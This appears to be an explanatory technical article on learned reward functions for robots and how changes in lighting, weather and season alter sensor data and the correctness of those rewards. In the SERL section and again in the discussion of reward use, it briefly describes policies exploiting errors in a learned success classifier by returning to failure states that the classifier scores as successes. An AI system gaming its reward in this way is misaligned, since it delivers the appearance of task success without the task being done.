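# Robustness of learned robot reward functions to changes in lighting and weather

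## Learned reward functions and where robots use them

A reward function in robotics assigns a number to a robot's situation or behaviour, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An engineer can write the function by hand or fit it to data, in which case it is called a learned reward function. Robots use learned reward functions in training, in planning and in judging whether a task has succeeded. Most of these functions take camera images as input. Pixel values depend on the lighting as well as the objects in view, so switching off a lamp can change the score even though the task is the same. Outdoors, rain, snow and the time of year also change the image, and sometimes they change the task itself. For example, a robot needs a different route over wet clay than over dry clay.

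### A plug and a field

When a robot arm pushes a plug into a socket, the *state* is the actual physical situation: where the pins sit relative to the holes, how deep they have gone, and how hard metal presses on plastic. The arm has no direct access to most of this. Its *observation* is whatever its sensors report. In *PAKT*, Johannsmeier and Narang (2026) trained an arm on tasks like this, including pressing memory modules into a computer's mainboard. The observation was two colour images from cameras on the wrist, plus the position, orientation and velocity of the hand. The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. In their set-up, it outputs a small movement of the hand ten times a second.

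The reward is 1 once the module is fully in its slot and 0 before then. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, looks for the policy with the largest expected total

$$E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $s_t$ is the state and $a_t$ the action at step $t$. The discount $\gamma$ lies slightly below 1 (0.97 in PAKT) and makes an early success worth more than a late one. In this formula the reward depends on the state. A learned reward that reads a camera depends on the observation instead, and one and the same state produces different observations under a ceiling lamp and beside a window.

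Another example is a wheeled robot that has to cross a field to a gate. Its state includes the firmness of the soil, the slope, and the stones under the grass. Its observation might be a camera image, distances from a lidar (a sensor that times laser pulses), and the jolts that an accelerometer measures. The policy sets steering and speed. The reward is higher when the robot makes progress towards the gate and lower when it drives over bad ground.

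*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. If the arm's training images were all taken on sunny afternoons and the arm then works at night under fluorescent tubes, the images look different but the correct reward is the same, because lighting doesn't affect whether the plug is seated. This is an appearance-only change. If the field robot's training data come from June and it drives in November, the grass has turned brown, which matters little, but the soil has also softened. This is a task-relevant change because the correct reward for crossing the soil is now lower. Seasons tend to bring both kinds of change at once, in the same image.

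### Why engineers fit rewards to images

In *SERL*, Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) released a software package for training real robot arms by reinforcement learning, and their three demonstration tasks show the limits of hand-written rewards. For inserting a component into a circuit board, they could compute the reward from the position of the hand, assuming that the gripper holds the part rigidly. The other two tasks were threading a cable into a clip and moving a loose object between bins. The position of the hand does not determine where a cable or a loose object has ended up, so for these tasks they trained a classifier on images. Luo and colleagues remark that a robot that learns from images typically needs a perception system just to find out whether it has succeeded.

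Writing the perception system by hand is not a realistic alternative. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, the size PAKT uses, holds 49,152 numbers, and no short formula over those numbers separates a seated module from one that sticks out by half a millimetre. The hand-written reward for the circuit board is unaffected by lighting because it relies on joint positions, but it fails when the part slips in the gripper.

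A second reason to learn a reward function, which applies even when no images are involved, is that a good one is hard to write by hand. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car merging onto a motorway. A designer might give a reward of +1 for any action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the traffic and −1 for any action that does the opposite. That rule leaves out the gaps to the cars in front and behind, and the designer has to find a weight for each added term by trial and error.

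### The main kinds

A **success classifier** outputs the probability that the task is complete. It is the simplest learned reward and the most common in the line of work from SERL to PAKT.

A **progress model** estimates how far the task has advanced, often on a scale from 0 to 1. A success signal at the end of the task gives the robot no information about whether its current movement helps, does nothing or undoes earlier work. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for the growing interest in progress models. The training labels can come from people, as in reward sketching, where an annotator watches a recorded run and draws a curve of perceived progress along its timeline. Labels can also be computed from elapsed time, so that the frame at time $t$ in a successful demonstration of length $T$ gets the label $t/T$. This takes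 little effort, but it assumes that later frames always show more progress.

**Inverse reinforcement learning** starts from behaviour and infers the reward that would explain it. A common form writes the reward as a weighted sum of features,

$$R(s,a) = w_1\phi_1(s,a) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s,a),$$

where each $\phi$ measures something such as speed or distance to an obstacle and each weight $w$ sets how much it counts. The algorithm looks for weights under which the demonstrated behaviour comes out as the best available. In one well-known case that Arora and Doshi describe, researchers recovered an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features and then trained a helicopter on the resulting reward. The weak point is ambiguity. Many reward functions fit the same demonstrations, including the useless one that gives zero everywhere. For the field robot this has a practical side. If the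 drivers who supplied the demonstrations steered around patches that were both dark and wet, a penalty on darkness explains their driving as well as a penalty on water does, and the robot may then avoid the shade of a tree.

A **cost map** is a reward function for terrain. It divides the ground into patches and gives each a cost of crossing, which is a negative reward. A planner then picks the route with the lowest total cost. The costs can come from inverse reinforcement learning on recorded drives or from other data, such as how much the robot shook on similar ground.

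### A success classifier, from data to reward

Luo and colleagues describe the classifier in SERL as follows. It takes the observation $s$, which in their notation covers the camera image as well as the position of the hand, and outputs $p(e \mid s)$, the probability of the event $e$ that the task is complete. The reward is

$$r(s) = \log p(e \mid s),$$

which is zero when the classifier is certain of success and falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. A person supplies examples of success and of failure for training.

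The package also offers an alternative, VICE, to address a known weakness: a policy that maximises this reward may find failure states to which the classifier gives a high probability of success, and then keep returning to them. VICE adds every state the policy visits to the training data as a failure and refits the classifier after each round. This could backfire if the lamps change during training, though this is an inference and not a reported result. All images in the new light would enter the data as failures, while all the successes would come from the old light.

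Later in 2024, Luo, Xu and colleagues presented a successor with a simpler reward, HIL-SERL, in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. A separate classifier for each task gives a positive reward when the task is complete and zero otherwise. They decided against intermediate rewards for getting closer to completion, because designing them takes a long time, must be redone for each task and is sometimes not feasible.

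PAKT follows the HIL-SERL recipe, and Johannsmeier and Narang report the details. Before any policy training, an operator steers the arm through short runs and holds down a button while the task counts as complete. Frames recorded with the button down become positive examples (about 1,500 per task), and all others become negative examples (about 3,000). The operator deliberately includes near misses, such as a module that is only partly inserted, sits crooked, or touches the wrong slot. These hard negatives reduce false positives, in which the robot is rewarded for a task it has not yet completed.

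The images go through ResNet-10, a small image network that is pretrained on a large collection of photographs and whose weights stay fixed. Training takes 100 optimisation steps and changes only the layers on top, which output a single score $f$ for each image. A sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-f})$, maps the score to a value between 0 and 1, and the reward is 1 if that value exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. The classifier then stays frozen throughout the robot's training.

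The threshold of 0.85 corresponds to $f > \ln(0.85/0.15) \approx 1.73$. Setting it well above one half reduces false positives but misses some successes. Small changes in $f$ near the threshold can also flip the reward. In a hypothetical example, a seated module yields $f = 2.0$, which gives a probability of 0.88 and a reward of 1. If a dimmer lamp lowers $f$ to 1.5, the probability falls to 0.82 and the reward to 0. Under SERL's logarithmic reward, the same dimming would lower the reward only from −0.13 to −0.20.

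In PAKT's own setup, the arm running the full system succeeded in 98% of test insertions of memory modules, averaged over five training runs. However, the range of conditions the classifier can handle depends on those roughly 4,500 frames, and the near misses that Johannsmeier and Narang list all involve differences in geometry rather than lighting.

### What current models output

Many newer reward models can each handle many tasks. An engineer gives the model a video and a natural-language instruction instead of training a new classifier for each task. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, sorted 114 of these models by what they output.

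| Family | What the output gives | Typical form | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | whether the task is done, or will fail | success label, running failure score | 12 |
| Absolute progress | how far the task has advanced | number from 0 to 1 | 29 |
| Relative | which of two states, actions or runs is better | signed difference, preference | 23 |
| Temporal value | stage reached, time left or expected future reward | seconds to completion | 26 |
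| Hybrid | several of these together | progress, success and preference | 24 |

Only about a tenth of the methods give a yes-or-no judgment of the outcome, so a robot's "reward" in the current literature is more often a graded estimate. Two scores in the same numerical range can also mean different things. Dropping a cup should lower a progress score at once, but it may barely change an estimate of expected future reward if the robot can easily pick the cup up again.

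Liang and colleagues count only methods that build on CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, or on a later foundation model, a large network trained on broad data for reuse. This excludes small classifiers like PAKT's. Their inventory also lists each method's inputs. Nearly all the methods read images or video, while only about ten also take in the robot's own position or joint readings. Most current models therefore have no second input that would stay steady when the light changes.

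### Labelling, learning and run time

A change in lighting can harm a reward only if the system computes the reward from images taken in the new light. Whether that happens depends on when the system uses the reward. In *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 methods for scoring robot behaviour, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) find that these scores are used before, during and after policy training.

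*Labelling recorded data.* The reward model scores old recordings, and the scores decide which of them a policy should copy. In reward sketching, a model trained on a small set of hand-drawn curves scores a much larger archive. *TOPReward* (2026) takes its scores from the probabilities inside a general vision-language model and uses them to weight recorded demonstrations, so that the policy imitates the better parts more closely. On a small real arm the gains were modest. Placing a toy car in a box scored 3 out of 10, against 2 for unweighted copying, and stacking a cube scored 2.33 against 1, with partial credit. The light in the recordings can affect the scores, whatever the light in the laboratory on the day of scoring. An archive gathered over a year will contain both winter mornings and summer afternoons, so a model that scores dim footage lower will discard good demonstrations because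 of when they were recorded.

*Scoring a robot while it learns.* In PAKT, the classifier scores the wrist-camera images during each attempt, and the system stores the reward with the observation and action for later policy updates. If a lamp fails during training, all later rewards come from darker images, and the wrong ones stay in the store and continue to affect the policy. After training, the policy chooses its movements without the classifier. If the arm starts missing the socket a month later under new lamps, the new light cannot have corrupted its reward, because the system no longer computes one. The policy is the more likely cause, since it processes images from the same cameras through its own network. Testing a finished policy under unfamiliar light therefore gives little information about the reward that trained it.

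Some systems run the reward model while the robot works, using it to rank candidate actions before the arm moves, call a human for help, or raise an alarm. *Robometer* (2026) flags a failure when predicted progress stalls or drops sharply, as after a spill. A reward model used this way has to score images taken in whatever light the robot is working in. *SAFECAST* (2026) simulates this situation for a failure detector in table-top tasks. It makes the lighting warm and dim, or bluish and bright, while keeping the objects, the instruction and the simulator's own test of success the same.

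The uses also differ in how much error they tolerate. Liang and colleagues note that choosing among candidates requires only that they be ranked correctly, whereas a policy being trained to maximise the reward will exploit errors in it. A darker room that lowers all scores by the same amount therefore doesn't change which candidate ranks first, but it can push a good run below a fixed alarm threshold.

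The field robot is the most exposed to changes in lighting and weather. Its planner uses the cost map for as long as the robot drives. When the map comes from the robot's own cameras, the robot assigns a cost to each new stretch of ground using an image taken moments earlier, in that day's weather.

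## How light, weather and season change sensor data

A camera makes a series of adjustments, several of them automatic, before it stores a pixel value. These adjustments can almost completely hide a tenfold change in room light, but they can also make an unchanged object look different when something else moves into view. Outdoors, weather alters conditions in the air, on the lens and on the ground, and it affects lidar and radar as well as cameras.

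### From the lamp to the stored pixel

A matt surface reflects a fixed fraction of the light that reaches it, called its reflectance. Reflectance differs between colours of light. For example, green plastic reflects much of the green light and little of the red. *ShadingNet* (Baslamisli, Das and colleagues, 2019) starts from the usual simplified model, in which an image is the product of reflectance and illumination, and the illumination includes the colour of the lamp.

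The camera adds further factors, which Bergmann, Wang and Cremers (2017), in *Online Photometric Calibration of Auto Exposure Video for Realtime Visual Odometry*, set out in order. The lens delivers less light to the edges of the sensor than to its centre, the sensor collects light for the length of the exposure, and a response curve converts the total into a number between 0 and 255. The camera can also amplify the signal (the gain), which amplifies the noise with it. White balance divides each colour channel by the camera's estimate of the light's colour, as *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021) explains, so that white paper looks white under a yellowish bulb. Together these steps give the stored value of colour channel $c$ at one pixel:

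$$O_c = f(k\,b_c\,V\,\rho_c\,L_c), \qquad f(x) = 255\,\min(1,x)^{1/2.2}.$$

Here $L_c$ is the light that reaches the surface, $\rho_c$ the reflectance, $V$ the loss in the lens, $b_c$ the white-balance factor, and $k$ the exposure time multiplied by the gain. The exponent, commonly 1/2.2, is the gamma encoding, which reserves more of the 256 available values for dark tones. With that exponent, halving the light lowers the stored value by only 27%.

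The formula covers changes in the brightness and colour of the light. If a dimmer halves $L_c$ in all three channels and the camera doubles the exposure time, the product stays the same and so does the image, apart from noise and motion blur. A warmer bulb raises red relative to blue, and the white-balance factors can cancel that too if the camera estimates the light's colour correctly. *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?* (2019) simulated wrong estimates on ordinary photographs, and the accuracy of pretrained image classifiers fell by about 10% in most cases. The classifiers included ResNet-50, which is from the same family as the smaller network in PAKT's success classifier.

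Real cameras follow the formula only roughly. Manufacturers add their own colour and contrast adjustments, so two cameras with the same processing chip can store different values for the same scene. According to *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017), most modern chips also adjust tones locally, so a pixel's value depends partly on its neighbours.

### Shadows, highlights, saturation and flicker

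Exposure and white balance apply to the whole image, so they can only undo a change that is the same everywhere. Few changes in a real room are. When someone switches off one of several lamps, the entire scene gets darker but the shadows change too, as Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Physically-Based Lighting Generation for Robotic Manipulation*, point out. To represent this, Baslamisli and colleagues split the illumination into direct light from the source and ambient light from the surroundings, which makes the reflected light

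$$\rho\,(L_{\text{direct}}\cos\theta + L_{\text{ambient}}),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the direction of the light and the perpendicular to the surface. Moving the lamp changes $\theta$ by a different amount for each surface. In a cast shadow the direct part vanishes and the ambient part shrinks. The two parts can also differ in colour. Outdoors the ambient light often comes from the blue sky, and *Consistency-aware Shading Orders Selective Fusion for Intrinsic Image Decomposition* (2018) notes that shadows there are often bluish as a result. A white balance that suits the sunlit half of a field leaves the shaded half blue.

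*Learning Non-Lambertian Object Intrinsics across ShapeNet Categories* (2016) models shiny surfaces by adding a term for mirror-like reflection to the product of reflectance and illumination. The highlight on a plug's metal pins depends on where the lamp and the camera are, so it slides along the pins in a wrist camera's view as the hand moves.

The $\min$ in the formula represents saturation. Suppose two neighbouring surfaces give $x = 0.6$ and $x = 0.9$. If the light doubles and the exposure stays the same, both are stored as 255, and no later processing can recover the edge between them from that image. *The Causal Chambers* (2024) uses the same cut-off to model overexposure in a camera. *Bracketing Shows the Way* (Gamache, Lavertu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tunnel exit, where the range from darkest to brightest can reach 120 decibels, or a million to one. An 8-bit image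 spans 48 decibels, about 256 to one.

Many lamps on mains power flicker, brightening and dimming 100 or 120 times a second, and many cameras expose an image row by row. *BurstDeflicker* (2025) attributes the flicker artefacts in short-exposure images to this combination, because different rows are exposed at different points in the lamp's cycle. A brighter room can therefore make the artefacts worse, because automatic exposure shortens the exposure time.

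Jin and colleagues tested a policy under several of these changes. The arm had learned from demonstrations under white light, where it placed a plastic pear on a plate in 60% of attempts and a nut on a peg in 85%. In dim light, these rates fell to 50% and 55%. The arm never completed either task under a strong side light or with a blue highlight on one region of the scene. It also failed every time under pure red, green or blue light. This is an extreme case, since a red lamp leaves the green and blue channels with almost no signal for white balance to amplify. For this policy, the direction and colour of the light mattered more than its level.

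### Automatic exposure and the SO-101 experiment

Automatic exposure usually aims for a mean pixel intensity of about 50%, but *Active Illumination Control in Low-Light Environments using NightHawk* (2025) argues that this may not be the best target for robot vision. Because the target is an average over the whole frame, a dark gripper moving into view can brighten the rest of the image.

Cowling (2026), in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5× drop in environmental illuminance*, measured how much of a change in room light these automatic settings fail to correct. The robot was an SO-101, a low-cost six-joint arm, with two off-the-shelf USB cameras, one fixed in front and one on the wrist. It had 30 seconds to pick up a green ball and put it in a basket while ignoring two red balls. Cowling trained four policies on the same 50 demonstrations. ACT and Diffusion Policy learn the task without a pretrained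 robot model, while SmolVLA and π0.5 start from large pretrained vision-language-action models. Each policy made ten attempts in normal light in November 2026 and ten more the next day with the lamps off and the windows screened.

| | Training recordings | Normal light | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light at the workspace (lux) | about 500 | 519 | 45 |
| Front camera, mean brightness (0–255) | 157.7 | 161.3 | 155.9 |
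| Wrist camera, mean brightness (0–255) | 163.3 | 161.6 | 130.4 |
| Front camera, colour saturation | 0.110 | 0.162 | 0.103 |
| Successful attempts | – | 20 of 40 | 19 of 40 |

The room light fell by a factor of 11.5, but mean brightness fell by only 3% on the front camera and 19% on the wrist camera. Cowling undoes the gamma encoding and estimates that the recorded light fell by about 7% on the front camera and 38% on the wrist camera. Both cameras used automatic exposure and white balance, which most likely compensated for the rest of the drop in room light. With a fixed exposure, the formula above implies that the front camera's mean brightness would have fallen from 161 to roughly 55.

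No policy gained or lost more than one success in ten. The pooled change was −2.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −23 to +19). A drop of 20 points or more is therefore unlikely, but Cowling cannot rule out a drop of 10 points.

In normal light, the front camera's images were warmer and 47% more saturated than the training images, even though the lux level was the same as in the recordings. The low-light images closely matched the training colours. A light meter is evidently a poor guide to how similar an image is to the training data, and Cowling recommends comparing image statistics instead. He also recommends logging the camera settings, because they can reset unnoticed when someone reconnects a camera. On this rig, the front camera's flicker filter was set to 60 Hz, although the local mains run at 50 Hz.

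The experiment tested only policies, and no reward model scored the images. A reward model on the same cameras would have received the same nearly unchanged frames, so the result is little evidence of how either kind of model copes with dark ones. Cowling did not run a comparison with locked exposure, so the role of automatic exposure is inferred from the images and the settings. The low light also came from a different source, colour and direction, and on a different day. With ten attempts per condition, the chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 40% was about 12%. An accidental repeat of Diffusion Policy's low-light block also scored 7 out of 10, but its outcomes matched the first run's at only 6 of the 10 ball positions, about as many as expected by chance.

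Even so, the measurements suggest why tests of lighting give different results. Simulated benchmarks often rank lighting among the most damaging changes, while an earlier study on a real robot found it one of the easier ones. Cowling suggests that the camera explains part of this gap, since a simulator changes the rendered image directly, while a real camera first corrects for the room's lighting.

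Automatic exposure takes time to adjust to a change in light. Gamache and colleagues drove a small remote-controlled car out of a tunnel, from 30 lux into 80,000 lux, and spaced the frames to imitate a speed of 32 metres per second. Automatic exposure adapted too slowly, and the images saturated. Cycling through three exposure levels, together with software that uses all three, cut the error in the estimated position by 78%. Driving into the tunnel did not cause this problem, because the light fell more gradually.

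### Fog

The standard model of fog combines a loss of light with an added veil. For a surface at distance $d$,

$$I = J\,t + A\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d},$$

where $J$ is the light the camera would receive from the surface in clear air, $A$ is the brightness of the fog itself and $\beta$ measures its density. The first term is attenuation. The second is airlight, the daylight that droplets scatter into the camera. Differences between two surfaces at the same distance shrink by the factor $t$, and distant objects fade towards $A$, so dark mud looks paler the further away it is. No single exposure setting can correct this, because $t$ changes with distance.

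Visibility figures from weather stations determine $\beta$. The meteorological optical range is the distance over which a beam of light falls to 5% of its strength, so $\beta$ is about 3 divided by that distance. Smith, Dudley and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision*, observed fixed targets with all three sensor types for two years at an English weather site. In one August fog, visibility fell to 49 metres. In that fog, $t$ is 0.54 at 10 metres and 0.16 at 30 metres, so a stone 10 metres ahead of the field robot keeps about half its contrast with the grass, and one 30 metres ahead keeps about a sixth. An object half a metre from a camera would lose about 3%.

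Fog weakens a lidar pulse on its way to the target and again on its way back, and the droplets reflect some of the light to the sensor. *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles* cites measurements in which a lidar registered no points beyond 20 metres when visibility was 50 metres. A 77 GHz radar has a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, far larger than fog droplets, so fog in the air should hardly affect it. But during a fog in March, Smith and colleagues saw radar returns weaken for hours while visibility stayed constant. They attribute this to water collecting on the targets and the sensor. The return from a target at 175 metres was still low after the fog had cleared.

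### Rain, snow and low sun

*Weather Classification Using an Automotive LIDAR Sensor* lists several ways rain affects an optical sensor, including water on its cover, drops in the air, wet targets and changes in the background light. Water on the cover can have a larger effect than the others. During light rain of less than 7 millimetres an hour, the sharpness of Smith and colleagues' camera images held steady for about half an hour, then began to swing widely as drops formed on the housing window. At times it fell below its level during a downpour that had peaked at over 100 millimetres an hour. The comparison is imperfect because the heaviest rain fell before sunrise and the analysis left out images with too little contrast, but the pattern means that rain rate alone cannot predict image quality. A drop on the lens also stays in the same part of the frame while the robot moves, whereas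 rain in the air makes pixel intensities fluctuate from one image to the next.

Rain weakens radar returns, but the loss is small at short range. At the English site, the return from a target at 175 metres dropped by 20 decibels, to a hundredth of its normal power, in the heaviest downpour, which also contained some hail. The fitted loss was about 0.16 decibels for each millimetre of rain per hour, so rain of 10 millimetres an hour would weaken the return by only 1.6 decibels at that range. The loss in the air would be smaller still for a robot that looks 10 or 20 metres ahead. Engineers often treat radar as immune to weather. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026), for example, leaves the radar data unaltered in its simulated rain and fog because earlier studies report negligible effects, which is compatible with these small losses. Heavy rain does add false echoes at short range, according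 to *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving*.

The effect of environmental conditions on lidar data depends heavily on the lidar model. In *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Conditions on Automotive Lidar Sensors*, Linnhoff, Hofrichter and colleagues (2022) ran three lidars side by side on a German airfield for six months, facing boards at 50, 58 and 66 metres. A roof kept most of the water off the sensors, so the figures mainly reflect conditions in the air.

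| | Blickfeld Cube 1 | Ouster OS1 | Velodyne VLP16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility at which fog starts to cause false returns | 2,500 m | 800 m | almost none at any visibility |
| Distance within which 95% of false returns in rain lie | up to 14 m | mostly 2.5 m | up to 18 m |
| Targets lost in heavy rain | the furthest, at about 70 mm/h | the furthest, at about 70 mm/h | all three, at about 50 mm/h |
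| False returns from direct low sun | yes | none | yes |

All three lidars use the same measuring principle at similar wavelengths. Linnhoff and colleagues attribute the differences between them to how each manufacturer processes the signal, so a cost map trained on data from one lidar may fail on another in the same rain. False returns are mostly close to the sensor, where a planner would treat them as obstacles directly ahead. In Smith and colleagues' rain data, the wet target appeared dimmer to the lidar but produced more points than when dry.

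Falling snow had little effect on whether the lidars detected the boards at the low snowfall rates in the data, but it produced false returns, up to 11 metres away for the Velodyne. The number of returns for a given snowfall rate differed more than twentyfold between days, perhaps because the flakes varied in size and wetness. Settled snow is a worse problem for cameras than falling snow. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) notes that snow and ice on a lens can block the view entirely. Even when the lens is clear, snow on the ground changes the image because a large white area lowers the automatic exposure, which darkens everything that is not white.

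Direct low sun saturates part of a camera image and casts long shadows across the rest. Above about 20,000 lux, direct sun also caused false returns in the Velodyne lidar, spread over the sensor's whole range in the direction of the sun. Sunlight reflected off a parked car had the same effect on both the Velodyne and the Blickfeld. Ordinary daylight from other directions did not change the strength of the returns in any of the three lidars.

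### Seasons, and sensors that do not depend on visible light

A change of season alters both the light and the reflectance $\rho$ in the image formula. Grass browns, fallen leaves cover the path, and wet soil looks darker than dry soil. White balance does not correct for this, because it adjusts for the colour of the light, not changes in the surfaces. At 52° north, the midday sun also drops from about 61° above the horizon in late June to 15° in late December, so the shadow of a one-metre post grows from half a metre to nearly four. Lidar distances do not depend on colour, but they do depend on shape, so tall summer grass can register as a raised surface where winter scans show flat ground.

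Thermal cameras record the heat radiation that surfaces emit, so switching off a lamp barely changes their images. However, they also rescale each image automatically. *Online Photometric Calibration of Automatic Gain Thermal Infrared Cameras* (2020) describes how the camera subtracts the lowest reading in the frame and divides by the range between the lowest and the highest. In a scene with readings from 10 to 20, a path with a reading of 15 gets the value 0.5. If a person with a reading of 35 walks into view, the path's value drops to 0.2 although its temperature has not changed. Weather also changes the temperatures themselves. Sunshine heats bare rock faster than damp soil, and rain tends to even out the temperature differences that make objects visible.

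Light and fog do not affect accelerometers or force sensors. Weather changes their readings mainly by changing the physical contact. A wheel jolts harder over frozen ruts than over the same ruts in soft mud, and a layer of snow can cushion both. A cable that has been lying in a cold room is stiffer, so the robot arm needs more force to bend it into its clip. Temperature can also shift a force sensor's zero point, so that it registers a small force when nothing touches it. Operators usually remove this error by resetting the sensor before a run.

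## What it means for a reward to be robust

A robust reward function stays correct when lighting and weather change, however much or little the camera image changes. Moving a lamp changes most of the pixel values but not the correct reward, while a film of clear ice on a path hardly changes the image but lowers the correct reward for driving there. Staying steady when the image changes is therefore not enough for robustness, because a reward function that does so could also fail to lower the reward when ice forms.

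### Invariance and sensitivity

The observation depends on two things:

$$o = g(s, e).$$

The task state $s$ consists of the facts relevant to the robot's task, such as how far a plug has gone into its socket or where a wheeled robot stands in a field. The conditions $e$ are the light, the weather and the season. The function $g$ covers everything between the world and the stored data, including the lens and the automatic exposure. The correct reward, $r^*(s,e)$, is the number someone who knew all the facts would assign. The learned reward, $\hat r(o)$, depends only on the observation $o$.

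A robust reward meets two requirements, invariance and sensitivity. Invariance means that the score stays the same whenever the correct reward does:

$$r^*(s,e) = r^*(s,e') \;\Rightarrow\; \hat r(g(s,e)) = \hat r(g(s,e')).$$

A robust reward is invariant to changes that affect only appearance and sensitive to changes that matter for the task. When the correct reward changes, the learned reward moves in the same direction, and by the same amount if the robot's planner or training depends on amounts. Most robots do not need scores to be exactly equal, and it is usually enough for them to agree within a margin that is small compared with the differences that matter for the task.

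Whether a change in weather is appearance-only or task-relevant depends on the robot's task. Rain outside the window is an appearance-only change for an arm that inserts plugs, but rain on clay is task-relevant for the field robot. One could count wet clay as part of the task state instead, but then an engineer would have to decide in advance which weather matters.

Robustness is also different from accuracy. A classifier that mistakes a crooked memory module for a seated one in every light is inaccurate, but its error doesn't depend on the light. A function that returns 0.5 for every image is perfectly invariant but useless. *PRM-as-a-Judge* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) excludes such functions by requiring that, in a model that scores robot videos, small differences that matter to the task produce different scores.

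### Ice, hidden kerbs and light switches

A reward function should respond to ice on a path, but a camera image may not show whether ice is there. Suppose that the correct reward for crossing a stretch of tarmac is −1 when it is wet and −5 when it is icy, and that both look the same in the image. Any function of that image gives both the same score, so it is wrong by at least 2 in one of the two cases. If one in twenty training images is of icy tarmac and the rest are of wet tarmac, a model trained to minimise squared error will predict the average, −1.2, which is off by 0.2 when the tarmac is wet and by 3.8 when it is icy. A larger network or more images of the same kind would not help, but a measurement of wheel slip might.

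Snow that hides a kerb changes both the driving conditions and the image. The ground offers less grip, which should lower the reward. The penalty for driving off the kerb should stay the same, but the image no longer shows where the kerb is. Ji and colleagues allow for such situations by letting a reward model take the whole history of observations and actions as input. Locating the kerb would require a history that goes back to before the snowfall, or a map.

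Suppose someone tells a household robot to switch on a lamp. A reward that ignored all changes in brightness could not register success, but the reward should still ignore daylight, because a room that is bright at noon with the lamp off is a failure. The same rise in pixel values can therefore indicate success or be irrelevant, depending on its cause. For a reward model that takes instructions in natural language, the required invariance also changes with the instruction. If the next request is to put a cup on a shelf, the reward should ignore the lamp as well.

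### A reward for driving in the sun

Sunlight itself can determine the correct reward. Shah, Bhorkar and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Visual Navigation*, trained a wheeled robot to behave like a solar-powered vehicle. Their system, ReViND, learned from 30 hours of existing recordings of a robot in an office park, without any trial and error of its own. Each step before the goal had the reward

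$$R = -1 + 0.75\cdot \mathbb{1}_{\text{sun}},$$

where $\mathbb{1}_{\text{sun}}$ is 1 in the sun and 0 in the shade, and reaching the goal gave 0. Shah and colleagues interpret this as an energy budget: a step costs one unit, and sunshine returns three quarters of it. A sunny detour can therefore be up to four times as long as a shaded route before it costs more, leaving discounting aside.

The sun labels came from a hand-written rule. An image was labelled "sunny" if most of the pixels in its bottom centre, which mostly shows the ground just ahead, met fixed thresholds for hue, saturation and brightness. For grass and pavement, Shah and colleagues instead trained image classifiers on a small set of manual labels.

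The reward changed the robot's routes. In one test, the robot made a large detour through a concrete parking lot without tree cover. The average sun score was 0.68, compared with 0.61 for a version trained only to reach the goal, but a measure that combines success with short routes fell from 0.87 to 0.64. On routes of 150 to 500 metres, the sun score was 0.74, compared with 0.63 for an earlier navigation system that ignores the reward, with five trials each. The sun scores are averages of the reward itself, so if the rule mislabels some ground, the error affects the evaluation as well as the training.

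A robust version of this reward would respond to sunshine but not to other causes of a bright image, such as pale concrete or a long exposure. Fixed colour thresholds cannot fully separate sunshine from these other causes. Shah and colleagues list seasonal variation in "sunniness" as a limitation. Even a correct label can lead to a wrong reward, because whether 0.75 is the right value depends on how much energy the sun delivers. At 52° north, the sun's lower angle alone means that a flat solar panel at midday in late December receives about 30% of the direct sunlight it receives in late June. If 0.75 is right for June, the figure for December is about 0.22.

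Some errors in this reward would not change the route. If the winter sun never passed the thresholds, every step would cost 1, and if every image passed, every step would cost 0.25. In both cases the robot would take the shortest path. The route goes wrong when the labels are wrong in some places and right in others, for instance when pale concrete in the shade counts as sunny.

### Similarity to a goal image

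One common way to score a robot's progress is to compare the current camera image with a picture of the finished task. Ji and colleagues argue that such a score generally differs between situations that are equally good. Their proposition rests on these premises:

1. A camera turns each state $s$ of the robot and its surroundings into an observation $g(s)$. In this notation the lamp is part of $s$.
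2. The score is $E(s) = f(g(s), o_{\text{ref}})$, where $o_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference image and $f$ measures similarity.
3. Two states are task-equivalent if they satisfy the same success conditions and agree on everything that matters to the task. A consistent measure of progress gives task-equivalent states the same score.
4. There are two task-equivalent states, $s_a$ and $s_b$, that look different to the camera.
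5. The function $f$ is not constant, so at least some images get different scores.

Ji and colleagues conclude that $E(s_a) \neq E(s_b)$ for "generic" (almost all) choices of the reference image. The similarity score is then not a consistent measure of progress. Their examples are a grasp that succeeds with the wrist at different angles, a symmetrical object with several valid final positions, and a part that becomes less visible as it enters a hole. The same seated plug lit from the left and from the right also fits the premises.

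However, the proof has a gap. Premise 5 guarantees that $f$ gives different scores to some pair of images, but not to the images of $s_a$ and $s_b$. For example, a function that estimates the depth of the plug in each image and compares the depths is not constant, but if its estimates are correct, it gives the two lamp positions the same score for every reference image. The conclusion holds for plain pixel distance, because two different images get the same score only if the reference is exactly equally far from both, and almost no image is. For a distance between image features, the argument works only if the features differ between $s_a$ and $s_b$. The proposition therefore does not rule out a similarity score that is robust to lighting.

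A change in lighting can easily alter raw pixels more than the difference between success and failure at the task does. Suppose a dimmer lamp lowers every value by 20 in an image with 49,152 values, the size PAKT uses. The image of a seated module is then at a Euclidean distance of $20\sqrt{49{,}152} \approx 4{,}434$ from a reference image taken in the old light. If a module that sticks out changes only 300 of the values, by 100 each, its image in the old light is only $100\sqrt{300} \approx 1{,}732$ from the reference, so the failure is much closer to the goal image than the success is.

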